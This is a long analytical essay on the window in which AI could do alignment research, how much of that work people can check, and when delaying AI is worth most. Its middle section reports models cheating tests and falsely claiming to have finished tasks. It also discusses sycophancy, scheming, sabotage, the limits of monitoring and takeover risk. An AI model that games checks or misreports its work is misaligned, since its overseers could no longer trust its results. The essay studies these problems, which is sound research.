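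On the middle reading, the early years are over for scored work but continue for other work until AI can choose good questions and judge the answers. If OpenAI's automated researcher arrives on schedule in March 2028 and has those skills, the early years will last about 16 more months from late November 2026. Mowshowitz's forecast for full automation allows for a similar or later date. Both dates are for AI research in general, and the forecaster who scored ten research areas ranked alignment theory last, so AI may take longer to become good at conceptual work. But if other AI systems became dangerous in the meantime, those extra early years would shorten the window.

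These dates could easily be wrong by years, so the best guide is whether agents start to succeed at open questions. If the test by Kirgis and colleagues were repeated on alignment questions and the original authors accepted most of the agents' papers, that would be good evidence that the window for the rest of the work was opening.

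## How much AI-produced alignment research can be checked and relied on

Even if agents start to answer open research questions, people still have to decide which answers to believe. In the earlier examples, how much the arrival date mattered depended heavily on the usable share u, the fraction of AI output that people can rely on. Nobody has measured u, and it probably differs greatly between kinds of research.

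### How AI research can mislead without intent

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists several ways people can fail to evaluate AI research. The AI may be sycophantic, producing work that plays to its judges' biases. It may reward hack, which means cheating to get a good evaluation, for instance by getting around the tests on its code. People may also be unable to tell what to make of the output at all, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness. All of these can happen even if the AI has no plan to harm anyone.

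Current models sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, cites the developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. But the behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and the work also becomes harder for people to check.

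Copies of a model are also likely to share blind spots because they have the same weights and training data, whereas human researchers have different backgrounds and disagree with each other. A copy reviewing another's work may catch careless slips but miss errors that both are prone to.

The possibility of deliberate sabotage by a misaligned system adds to the checking that all AI research needs.

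### Why a convincing safety assessment can be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside in their main argument. They describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to study how to align the next. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. A wrong assessment can lead developers to use a misaligned system for the next round of safety research.

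The argument depends on the kind of task. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that they have clear criteria for success. Others are fuzzy, and reasonable experts can disagree about whether the result is good. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble because people judge them well. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, although they had no good evidence for it.

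Assessing an AI's safety involves at least two tasks of this dangerous kind. One is judging how far indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, applies to the AI being assessed.

The other task is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors are related. In a made-up example, suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption about how models work, and that a scheming model would then pass every test. The chance of scheming then falls only to about 1 in 6, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly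 lower it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on experiments eventually correcting their mistakes, as happened when physicists gave up the ether, because developers might deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. Training agents on human approval doesn't solve this problem, since the agents would learn to produce whatever convinces people, even when their judgment is wrong.

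Human researchers can make all of these mistakes too, but AI errors may be harder to spot. Agents make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Later agents may also devise their own measures of alignment, and any flaw in a measure would affect all the research that uses it. A solution for aligning superintelligence might even depend on arguments that no human can follow.

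These reasons are plausible. We cannot infer from them how often such errors would occur, but they show that u cannot capture everything that could go wrong. Developers might be able to rely on 90 per cent of the individual findings and still combine them into a wrong conclusion. The formula would count that 90 per cent as usable even if the decision based on it was disastrous.

### Automating the research that people can check

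Carlsmith shares much of this worry but thinks it applies to some kinds of research more than others, because people evaluate them differently. In some work they only need to see whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation predicts new results. He puts mathematics in the same group because people are fairly reliable at checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little but think and argue.

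Much of alignment research is normal science, so he proposes automating the experimental part first. People have a good record of judging experiments. Experiments on AI can also run at computer speed, and researchers can look inside a model far more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain. Developers would then use the automated researchers to run a vast number of experiments on evaluation methods, and use the improved methods to check AI-produced conceptual research.

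He suggests several ways to test such methods. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice them. A model trained only on data up to a certain date could also forecast events that have since happened.

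The 2026 trials support the first half of this proposal for problems that a program can score, since the agents' best fixes held up on hidden benchmarks. The evidence on open-ended experiments is more mixed. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues wrote poor papers, but the reviewers recognized this. Bad research that people reject wastes computing power but misleads no one. However, those reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, and few new questions will have reviewers who know the answers so well.

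The second half is more doubtful, because Carlsmith's tests all have a known answer to compare against, and a new theory of how AI systems acquire goals does not. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if developers train an AI on easy tasks and hope the skill carries over to hard ones, they can measure whether it did only if they can already judge performance on the hard tasks. Otherwise they need a theory that reliably predicts what carries over.

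Methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones have a similar problem. In a debate between two AI systems, a human judge might only have to settle the one step the argument depends on. A safety assessment is harder to break up this way because its parts are probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that recombines them satisfactorily. They suggest having agents condense a large body of findings into a few new studies, which people could check more easily.

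Carlsmith agrees that people have a weak record on conceptual questions. He is still cautiously optimistic, partly because he wants AI that matches the best human experts, and its work should be easier to judge than superhuman research. He also thinks building such an AI mostly requires more experiments of the kind people already do, although deciding whether it is safe enough would still be partly a conceptual judgement.

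Carlsmith's proposal also needs time, because developers would have to automate the experiments and improve the methods of checking before relying on AI for conceptual work. If the whole window lasts a year, the last stage might get a few months. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rush through automated alignment research while AI is rapidly improving itself, and he wants developers to slow down even if the automation works.

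### Judging the researcher instead of the research

Another approach is to establish that an AI reasons well, and then trust its conclusions even when nobody can check them directly. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer defended a version of this in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that if people cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, an AI that learns from their judgments will produce the arguments they like.

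Yudkowsky imagined the funder Open Philanthropy training an AI in 2020 to find mistakes in the funder's views. If the judges in its essay contests about its mistakes always gave the prize to someone who said AI risk was even smaller than the funder believed, an AI trained on those verdicts would not learn to warn the funder that it was underestimating the risk.

Clymer wrote a further post on the objection, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. In the original discussion, he answered that developers should train an AI to imitate how people improve their views over time, rather than the views they hold now. He would compare how it responds to new evidence with how the most reasonable humans do. If it does as well and is not seriously misaligned, he expects that letting it reason for a long time would produce results about as good as people would reach with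 much more time.

Clymer illustrated this with a chain of simulations. A simulation of a top researcher working for three months helps create one that can do six months of work, which helps create one that can do twelve, and so on up to decades. Each simulation only has to judge a successor slightly more capable than itself. One commenter replied that many copies working for three months cannot always replace one person thinking for six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. Clymer agreed that the chain was probably very inefficient. He instead expects developers to train AI mainly on tasks with checkable answers, with a little training on harder-to-check tasks at the end.

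A remaining problem is whether good reasoning on familiar tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones. Another commenter compared the AI to a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of an economy and makes terrible decisions. The musician's kindness was real, but it did not include the skills the new job required. A third thought developers could probably establish that an AI tries hard on long, confusing tasks, but said behavioural tests would not make this easy.

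Clymer's reply is most convincing where researchers can watch an AI change its mind as results come in. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues failed that test because they did not rethink their designs when criticized, though it is encouraging that people could see the failure.

The reply is weaker for questions that human experts have debated for decades without agreeing, since imitating how they improve their views may only reproduce the disagreement. Imitation would also achieve, at best, only what the imitated researchers would have achieved with more time. If thousands of AI systems imitate the same few people, they will share those people's blind spots.

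### The limit set by human review

Until one of these approaches works, people have to review much of the AI research themselves, and their time sets a limit. Let r be the amount of AI output, measured in researcher-years, that people can review in one year. Usable AI labour can then be no more than r, however many AI systems are running. Since the AI systems produce m researcher-years per year,

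u ≤ r/m.

Once people are reviewing as much AI-produced research as they can, running ten times as many AI systems adds no usable research and cuts the usable share of the output to a tenth.

Suppose all 1,000 human researchers in the earlier example spend a one-year window only reviewing, while AI systems produce 100,000 researcher-years of work. The table shows the most the reviewers could achieve, assuming everything they check is sound.

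| Output one person can review in a year | Usable share, at most | Total if the window opens in 3 years | Total if it opens in 15 years | Gain in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 researcher-years | 3% | 6,000 | 18,000 | 12 points |
| 10 researcher-years | 10% | 13,000 | 25,000 | 7 points |
| 50 researcher-years | 50% | 53,000 | 65,000 | 2 points |

To make half of the output usable, each person would have to review a year of a researcher's work in about a week. That pace may be possible for work that a program can score. A program did the scoring in Anthropic's August trial, so people could concentrate on the few best methods. That pace seems unlikely for conceptual work, where a reviewer has to think through the argument.

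Software companies are already running into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product.

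By April 2026 developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. The number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

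These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled, as we would expect if each person can carefully review only so much. The company kept up by letting more code through with little or no human attention.

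He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not clearly increase afterwards. Perhaps much of the missing human review was unnecessary, or AI reviewers replaced it adequately. If so, r matters less than the table suggests.

But these crude measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it only describes how review changed, so it cannot show how much of the change AI caused. Users also notice when software breaks, while a mistake in alignment research might go unnoticed until a misaligned system is in use.

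Other studies of software agree that human review is limited, but differ on how much work AI code creates. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took reviewers 11.8 per cent more rounds. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to approval.

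*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read the output of another. This is quick, but both copies may have the same blind spots. The paper also cites experiments in which developers who learned a programming library with AI's help understood it less well, so the limit r could fall as people come to depend on AI.

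Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If those people cannot, work on that part stops until they can. Sampling takes far less time than reviewing everything, and it could reveal a general loss of understanding. But the auditors would not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour better than the rest of the industry can, and alignment research depends heavily on understanding those causes.

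### Cotra's dilemma

Checking only a sample of the research saves time by leaving most of it unchecked. Developers then face the dilemma Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, in which checking everything slows the work but not checking may give AI systems the power to take over.

Checking everything limits usable alignment research to r. Capabilities research is less limited, because programs can score more of its results. Adding AI labour could therefore bring dangerous AI closer without increasing the amount of usable alignment research, and halving the time available would halve how much people could review. A company that checks carefully would also fall behind competitors that do not, unless they all agreed to slow down.

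If people check very little of the research, human review no longer limits its pace. But AI systems then produce the tests, training data and safety assessments for their successors, and nobody knows whether these are sound. A misaligned system would have many opportunities to gain power, and even aligned systems could pass on a serious error.

Cotra thinks the crucial step is to combine alignment, control and interpretability methods until developers feel comfortable relying on what the AI systems produce. They could do this gradually, for example by trusting AI with scored experiments long before they trust it to judge whether a successor is safe. But deciding when to extend that trust is a conceptual judgement that developers cannot leave to systems they do not yet trust, so they will have to make it with whatever understanding they have at the time.

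## What the years before the window supply

Much of the understanding people bring to that decision will come from the early years. In the simple model, enough usable AI labour can replace any amount of early work. This is wrong for anything that takes a long time however many workers are available. It is also wrong if AI systems need earlier research to build on, in which case it matters whether today's research will still apply to the systems that eventually become dangerous.

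### Research that has to happen in order

Serial research has steps that must be done in order, so adding researchers does not shorten it. In 2022 an alignment researcher gave a simplified example of why this matters. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 are easy to divide among researchers, and 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of research that take 25 years each, because every step builds on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, the field can finish in time. If someone's work brings AGI two years closer, the field fails, even if that work also completes all 900 of the divisible researcher-years.

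The researcher was answering colleagues who justified work on AI capabilities by saying that it also helped alignment. But the example poses the same problem for the window argument, which also counts labour in researcher-years. AI systems could do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a single year without providing 25 consecutive years of research.

Thousands of people can at once observe how current models behave, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is hard to split up. The researcher doubted that anyone could produce something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without spending several years reworking the basic ideas. Whole fields can move even more slowly, because they often grow up around concepts that are subtly wrong. Their students learn enough from the flawed framework to see its problems, and are young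 enough to find a new approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, they will not fit into five years, even with a sudden influx of money and talent at the end.

Commenters disagreed about how much alignment work is serial. One pointed out that the examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody has worked out how to align an AI even in principle. Once somebody does, large teams could build and improve a solution in parallel. Another commenter thought that interpretability, which looks easy to divide, also has serial parts, such as working out how to interpret a new kind of model at all.

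The 2026 trials are consistent with both views. Anthropic's agents could work on known faults in parallel because people had already defined the faults and built benchmarks for them. Nobody has shown that more agents would speed up that earlier step.

In reply to the example, one commenter thought the key variable was the time between people understanding the basic shape of the systems that will become AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, rather than the date of AGI. The commenter estimated that each doubling of that time might be worth something like 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future.

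This resembles the window argument in making a duration matter more than a date, but the commenter's interval starts much earlier than the window. Someone else in the discussion suggested that people already understand the basic shape of AGI, describing it as a massive transformer model trained on human feedback. If so, the interval had begun by 2022, and because its start is fixed, its length depends directly on the arrival date. Counting from 2022, superintelligence in 2030 gives 8 years and superintelligence in 2046 gives 24. The difference is about 1.6 doublings, worth roughly 0.8 to 1.6 per cent, so the date matters about as little on this view as it did in the earlier example with plentiful AI labour.

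If nobody knows the basic shape yet, the interval has not started and might never start, and a later arrival need not lengthen it. Another commenter expected developers to build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, which could happen if an evolutionary search over programs found one by chance.

### How far AI can shorten a sequence

A short formula gives the limit on how much AI can speed up a research programme. Suppose the programme would take T years at the human pace, a fraction s of that time cannot be sped up at all, and AI does the rest k times faster. The programme then takes

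time = s·T + (1 − s)·T/k.

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/s. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs on more processors. A ten-year programme with s = 0.2 needs at least two years, so it cannot fit into a one-year window however good the AI is. With s = 0.05 it needs at least half a year.

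| Share of a ten-year programme that AI cannot speed up | Time if AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |

Even if only 5 per cent of the programme cannot be sped up, AI must do the rest 19 times faster to finish within a year. With Cotra's tenfold speed-up, the programme would overrun the window by more than five months.

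People can complete part of the fixed time before the window opens. In the 20 per cent case, they need to finish at least one of the two fixed years before a one-year window. They can do that if AGI is three years away, so this programme would not benefit from a further twelve years. In general, with unlimited AI help on everything else, a programme can finish if its fixed part takes no more than 4 years when the window opens in 3 years, and no more than 16 when it opens in 15. The later date therefore changes the outcome only for programmes with a fixed part of between 4 and 16 years. If AI could not shorten the 25-year lines of research in the 2022 example, they would not finish in time on either date.

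This assumes that people start now on the right programme. It also assumes that the fixed steps can come first, which is false if they depend on results that only AI will be able to produce.

AI might think faster than people, which would make the limit less severe. Adding researchers does not shorten a chain of thought, but a researcher who thinks faster finishes it sooner. AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would get through 25 years of human thinking in two and a half years. Finishing in one year would require thinking 25 times as fast. So most serial thinking belongs in the part of the formula that AI speeds up, and s covers only the steps whose pace does not depend on how fast the researcher thinks.

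This is probably the best reply to the serial argument, but it only works if AI can do conceptual research. If the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had thought faster, they would only have written the same unambitious papers sooner. Whether fast thinking can replace a new generation of researchers is also unclear. New models appear every few months, but each learns from much the same literature as the last, so it may inherit the concepts that need replacing.

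Even a very fast thinker is partly limited by how long experiments take. Suppose a line of research needs 50 experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If each takes 30 minutes, like the training runs in Anthropic's August trial, the series takes about a day. If each takes a week, it takes almost a year. Slow experiments are likely in research on faults that only appear after a model has worked for days, or on how people behave after using a model for some time.

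Researchers with enough computing power can avoid some of the waiting by running later experiments before they know the earlier results. If every experiment has two possible outcomes, they can complete five steps in the time of one by running the experiments for every combination of outcomes at once, which takes 31 experiments instead of 5. Ten steps would take 1,023. A modest amount of extra computing power can therefore save a little serial time, but the amount needed roughly doubles with each extra step.

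The other source of delay is the time people need to understand new theories. If developers will not build on a theory until their own staff understand it, and staff need three months to learn each one, developers can build on only four a year, even if AI produces one every week. Hiring more people would not solve this problem, as it would the shortage of reviewers discussed in the previous section. Developers could let the AI systems keep building and have staff catch up afterwards, but they would then be relying on several layers of theory that nobody had checked.

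### Laws, stockpiles and institutions

Some preparations take calendar time no matter who does the thinking. AI could draft a bill in an afternoon, but legislators still have to debate and pass it, and companies usually get time to comply. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits it requires start in 2028. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers have since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The last of these will take effect about seven years after the proposal.

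If the window opens in March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher, the second EU date falls five months into it. A government that started on a similar law only then would probably finish long after the window had closed. The laws in force during an early window will therefore mostly be those that legislators have already passed or are debating now.

Governments can act much faster in an emergency, and in 2020 many closed schools and borders within weeks of recognising the Covid-19 pandemic. But a rule passed in a hurry still needs people who can enforce it. When Wiblin suggested to Cotra on 80,000 Hours that governments might require companies to devote half their computing power to safety, she asked what would count as safety research and who would check. Auditors would have to go from team to team inside the companies, and they would need deep technical knowledge that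 regulators mostly lack. The companies could agree on such a split among themselves, but she expected that to run into antitrust law. The early years are the time to train regulators and change antitrust rules.

Cotra's clearest example of work with a long lead time is stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment and building the infrastructure for them. AI might also have no great advantage at this work by the time it is good at the dangerous things the stockpiles protect against. She expects AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results can be judged quickly. A person can judge a white paper in minutes, which makes it easy to train AI to write good ones. Training AI to direct thousands of people and robots through a year-long plan is much harder, since the result takes a year to arrive. AI might therefore design an excellent piece of equipment but be little help in making billions of them.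 She advises some people to specialise now in whatever AI will find hardest when those dangers arise, although she notes that robots, if good enough by then, could speed up manufacturing too.

Stockpiles add nothing to total alignment research, but like other defences they can keep the window open longer, though perhaps only by days if AI is already improving itself very quickly. Defences built in advance would protect people against criminals or terrorists who use AI, whatever happens to the window.

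Funders and companies also have to prepare, though this takes months rather than decades. Cotra had considered a plan for Open Philanthropy to spend billions of dollars on AI labour once AI could do the research it funded. Its grants usually started with a junior employee and passed through as many as four layers of approval, which is too slow for spending that much money quickly. The company with the best AI might also refuse to sell access to it, or charge too much. A funder could protect itself against high prices by owning chips, or shares that rise in value when computing power becomes expensive. Cotra wanted AI companies to gradually increase the share of AI labour they devote to safety, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. AGI in 2030 leaves enough time for all of this if people begin now.

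Human enhancement, which MIRI's leaders want to attempt before alignment, has the longest lead time. A commenter on the 2022 example thought highly enhanced adults could exist in about 30 years, although the promising projects were short of money. The commenter also noted that adding people cannot shorten a pregnancy. On that estimate, AGI in either 2030 or 2045 would come too early for enhanced adults to help.

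### Leaving unfinished research for AI to continue

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that even hopelessly incomplete lines of research are worth pursuing when AGI is close, because people can direct future AI systems to work on them. Without this earlier work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of what to study. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can steer AI towards it, so partial progress made before the window opens can be useful even if people would need decades to finish the work.

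Nesov had in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Interpretability and AI control may be useful in the short term, so this defence matters less for them.

Anthropic's two trials in 2026 give Nesov's argument some support, since there were signs that published research and human directions helped the agents. But both trials used problems that could be scored, and the published work contained methods that were already nearly complete. The argument depends on AI being able to turn a half-finished theory into something that works, which nobody has tested.

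A commenter on Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines still make this kind of research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on current models or policy. Current theories may also be misguided, and AI systems that start from them could entrench their mistakes. He suggested leaving AI systems less guidance but making it better, perhaps by focusing on how to do the research and how to verify it. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested years in theory would like it to still matter.

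The worry about bad starting points is serious for the same reason that Nesov's argument is attractive. Copies of one model would probably all follow a flawed agenda, whereas some human researchers would ignore it. A good method of checking results is safer to leave behind than an agenda, because it helps AI systems and people reject mistaken ideas, including its developers' own. Another commenter similarly thought the most important things to hand over were a way to verify an approach and some evidence of whether it could ever work.

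Somebody must also choose to run the research. Nikola Jurkovic argued in the comments that AI companies will decide what their AI workforce does, so they will probably not use an agenda their leaders do not respect. He concluded that researchers should care more about their credibility, put themselves in a position to supervise AI systems, and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI can do it easily.

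Wentworth disagreed. He said no company keeps a large lead for long, so models nearly as good as the best will be for sale, and researchers can direct them at whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira doubted this, pointing out that companies control most of the computing power and will want it for their own research once that research is automated. Thane Ruthenis also doubted it. He thought companies might sell their best models only to large, wealthy customers or stop selling them at all, and added that once progress speeds up, a 90-day lead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

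Cotra's view falls between these. She expected the market to be fairly open when AI starts to automate AI R&D, with the leading companies about a month apart. The gap could widen after that, because when companies' growth is accelerating, the first to reach a given point pulls further ahead. Anthropic kept some models to itself in 2026, which supports the doubters' view. A researcher who plans to hand an unfinished agenda to AI should probably also plan how to get access to a good enough model.

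### Whether research on older systems still applies

Another argument is that most research done before anyone knows what AGI will look like is wasted. In 2013 hardly anybody expected large language models to be the most powerful AI systems of the 2020s, so alignment researchers were not studying anything like them. If AGI is as different from today's systems as today's are from those of 2013, current research will fit AGI as badly as 2013 research fits language models. Most of the good work would then happen in the few years after the right kind of system appears. It would make little difference whether AGI came in 5 years, based on language models, or in 15, based on something nobody has thought of yet.

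Paul Christiano made a related point in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post in which the AI company Conjecture opposed speeding up AI progress for the sake of alignment. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. He also thought the world would probably have been better off if developers had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but it would have been improving more slowly by then because developers would already have made the easy gains. People would have had more time to respond to the risk, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

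Conjecture agreed that faster progress had once been good, but thought this changed around GPT-2. It considered large language models one of the worse designs for safety and thought developers had chosen them largely by historical accident. On that view, releasing GPT-3 in 2010 would have committed the world to a bad design ten years sooner. Another commenter doubted that extra years of awareness would have helped, because concern about AI risk had arguably led some people to push capabilities harder.

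Christiano's scenario would have been better, on his account, because people would have spent more years with the kind of system that turned out to matter. It therefore does not show that the arrival date is unimportant. If language models lead to AGI, people have had that kind of system since about 2020, and each year of delay adds another year of relevant research.

A change of design would remove much of this advantage. Suppose 1,000 people do alignment research each year, and a new design leaves earlier research with a tenth of its value. If AGI arrives in 15 years and the design changes after 10, the 15 years of research are worth 6,000 researcher-years instead of 15,000. If the design changes after 13, they are worth 3,300, barely more than the 3,000 from a 3-year timeline with no change. The amount of useful research therefore depends mainly on how long people have with the final design,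 and a late AGI gives them a long time only if that design appears early.

The figure of a tenth is a guess, and the record of alignment ideas from before 2020 is mixed. The clearest success is training AI on human preferences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. Developers later applied the same method to language models to turn them into helpful assistants. It remains a standard part of training in 2026, with AI systems supplying some of the judgements.

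That is strong evidence that a method can survive a change of design, but weaker evidence that the early research made a difference, because Christiano argued that others would have developed the method anyway as it became commercially useful. He thought simpler techniques, such as training models to imitate good examples, worked nearly as well in early 2023. The method also has not solved the problem of people mistakenly approving a model's output.

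The idea of using AI to supervise AI has only partly carried over. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described combining several copies of the current system to oversee its next round of training. He hoped the system would remain aligned at each step, with the human's role minimal by the end. AI supervision is now routine, as in Anthropic's August trial, and Google DeepMind still studies debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018. But nobody has established that a system stays aligned from one step to the next, and the plan's safety depends on that.

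MIRI's early mathematical work has carried over least. Around 2015 its researchers tried to write down a goal that would make an agent accept being switched off without trying to prevent or cause it. Each proposal had flaws. The mathematics also described an agent that maximizes an explicit numerical goal, which is not how developers build language models. No leading company has said it uses these formulas in training. Developers still share the underlying concern, though, and now test whether their models resist shutdown.

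Three examples chosen with hindsight cannot give a rate, but they suggest what kind of early work lasts. Training on preferences needed only a system that learns and people who could compare its behaviour, so changes in AI design mattered little. The shutdown formulas assumed a particular internal design and lost most of their direct use when developers built something else. A tenfold discount is probably too harsh for the first kind of work and may be too generous for the second.

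The discount also depends on when AGI arrives. If it comes within three or four years, it will probably resemble the systems people are studying now, so the few remaining years should be unusually useful. If it comes in 2045, its design has much more time to change. The best use of the 2020s may then be to develop methods of checking results, describe clearly how AI can go wrong, and train people in both, because this work would still be useful after a change in design.

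## Whether a delay is worth more before the window or inside it

Companies and governments will probably tolerate only a limited delay, so people who want to delay dangerous AI have to choose when to do it. If AI systems will do most of the alignment research, a month of delay inside the window should be worth more than a month of delay now.

In the simple model, one month inside the window is worth 1 + u·m/h early months, where u·m is the usable AI labour and h is the number of human researchers. This is 51 in the example where people can use half of the AI output, and 3 where they can use only 2 per cent. If AI supplies the labour of only 100 workers, a month inside the window is worth almost the same as an early month. In the version where early work and window labour multiply, with three early years and a one-year window, an extra month in the window does about seven times as much as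 an extra early month, however much labour AI supplies.

This advantage disappears for laws and other preparations that AI cannot speed up, which gain one month from a month's delay whenever it happens.

One objection is that there is no evidence yet that alignment research becomes much more productive as AI systems improve. If it never does, u·m stays small and the timing of a delay hardly matters. Anthropic's August trial weakened this objection for problems that can be scored, but it still holds for open questions. A pause today would therefore add a lot of AI labour on scored problems, but little more than the usual months of human research on open questions.

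Zach Stein-Perlman, who had warned that Wentworth's readers might wrongly dismiss timelines altogether, examined the issue in *Slowing AI*. He asked what extra time is good for, what is different near the end, and whether delaying now makes it harder to delay later. Extra time helps research, but it also lets governments respond and the safety field grow. Developers can also use it for the extra work of making a system safe (the "alignment tax"), but only once the system exists. Near the end, researchers have better AI tools and a clearer idea of what dangerous systems will look like. Officials may also be more attentive, although events may be moving much faster. He concluded that, roughly speaking, late time is more valuable, but that how much more is unclear and many of the benefits depend on people realising that the end is near.

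He thought that slowing AI now mostly does not use up the chance to slow it later, because a policy that slows AI today makes similar policies more likely in future. The exception is a company's lead over its rivals, which it can use only once to gain time. Some policies unintentionally use up that lead. A temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size, for example, lets smaller developers catch up, while a higher price for computing power slows everyone by about the same amount.

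### Saving restraint for the sweet spot

Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI. He argues that if people can manage only a limited amount of it, there is a good case for using it once AI is in the sweet spot. Before then, AI systems are too weak to use the extra time for radical improvements in safety, and afterward, people have to work with systems that could already disempower humanity.

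He also considers the sweet spot much more frightening than the period before it, because the safeguards may be all that prevents a takeover, and the systems are probably good enough to improve AI very quickly if somebody uses them for that.

Carlsmith has two doubts about saving restraint for the sweet spot. First, the budget for restraint may not be fixed, because early restraint gives people practice in coordinating, builds the necessary infrastructure and makes stronger policies seem possible. Second, he thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race to the edge and brake at the last moment, because the race creates momentum and the people in charge may not brake in time. He concludes that there is no conclusive argument for concentrating restraint in the sweet spot.

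In the simple model, suppose each month of restraint used now leaves one month less for the window. If a month in the window is worth 51 early months, an early pause is worthwhile only if the practice creates nearly a full month of new willingness to pause for each month used. If it is worth three early months, just over two-thirds of a month is enough. So if AI labour turns out to be very useful, practice is a weak reason to pause early, unless Stein-Perlman is right that early restraint mostly doesn't reduce the restraint available later.

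Whether a company would actually slow down is harder to settle with arithmetic. A plan to pause inside the window is worth nothing if nobody carries it out, and outsiders have little reason to expect a company that has never delayed a model to follow through.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about timing from a different starting point. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. On these assumptions, launching now would give them longer lives on average than never launching, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent.

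Developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk, but people die in the meantime. In the simplest version, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r)·ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if developers launch today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1 in 40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1 in 1,400 after it.

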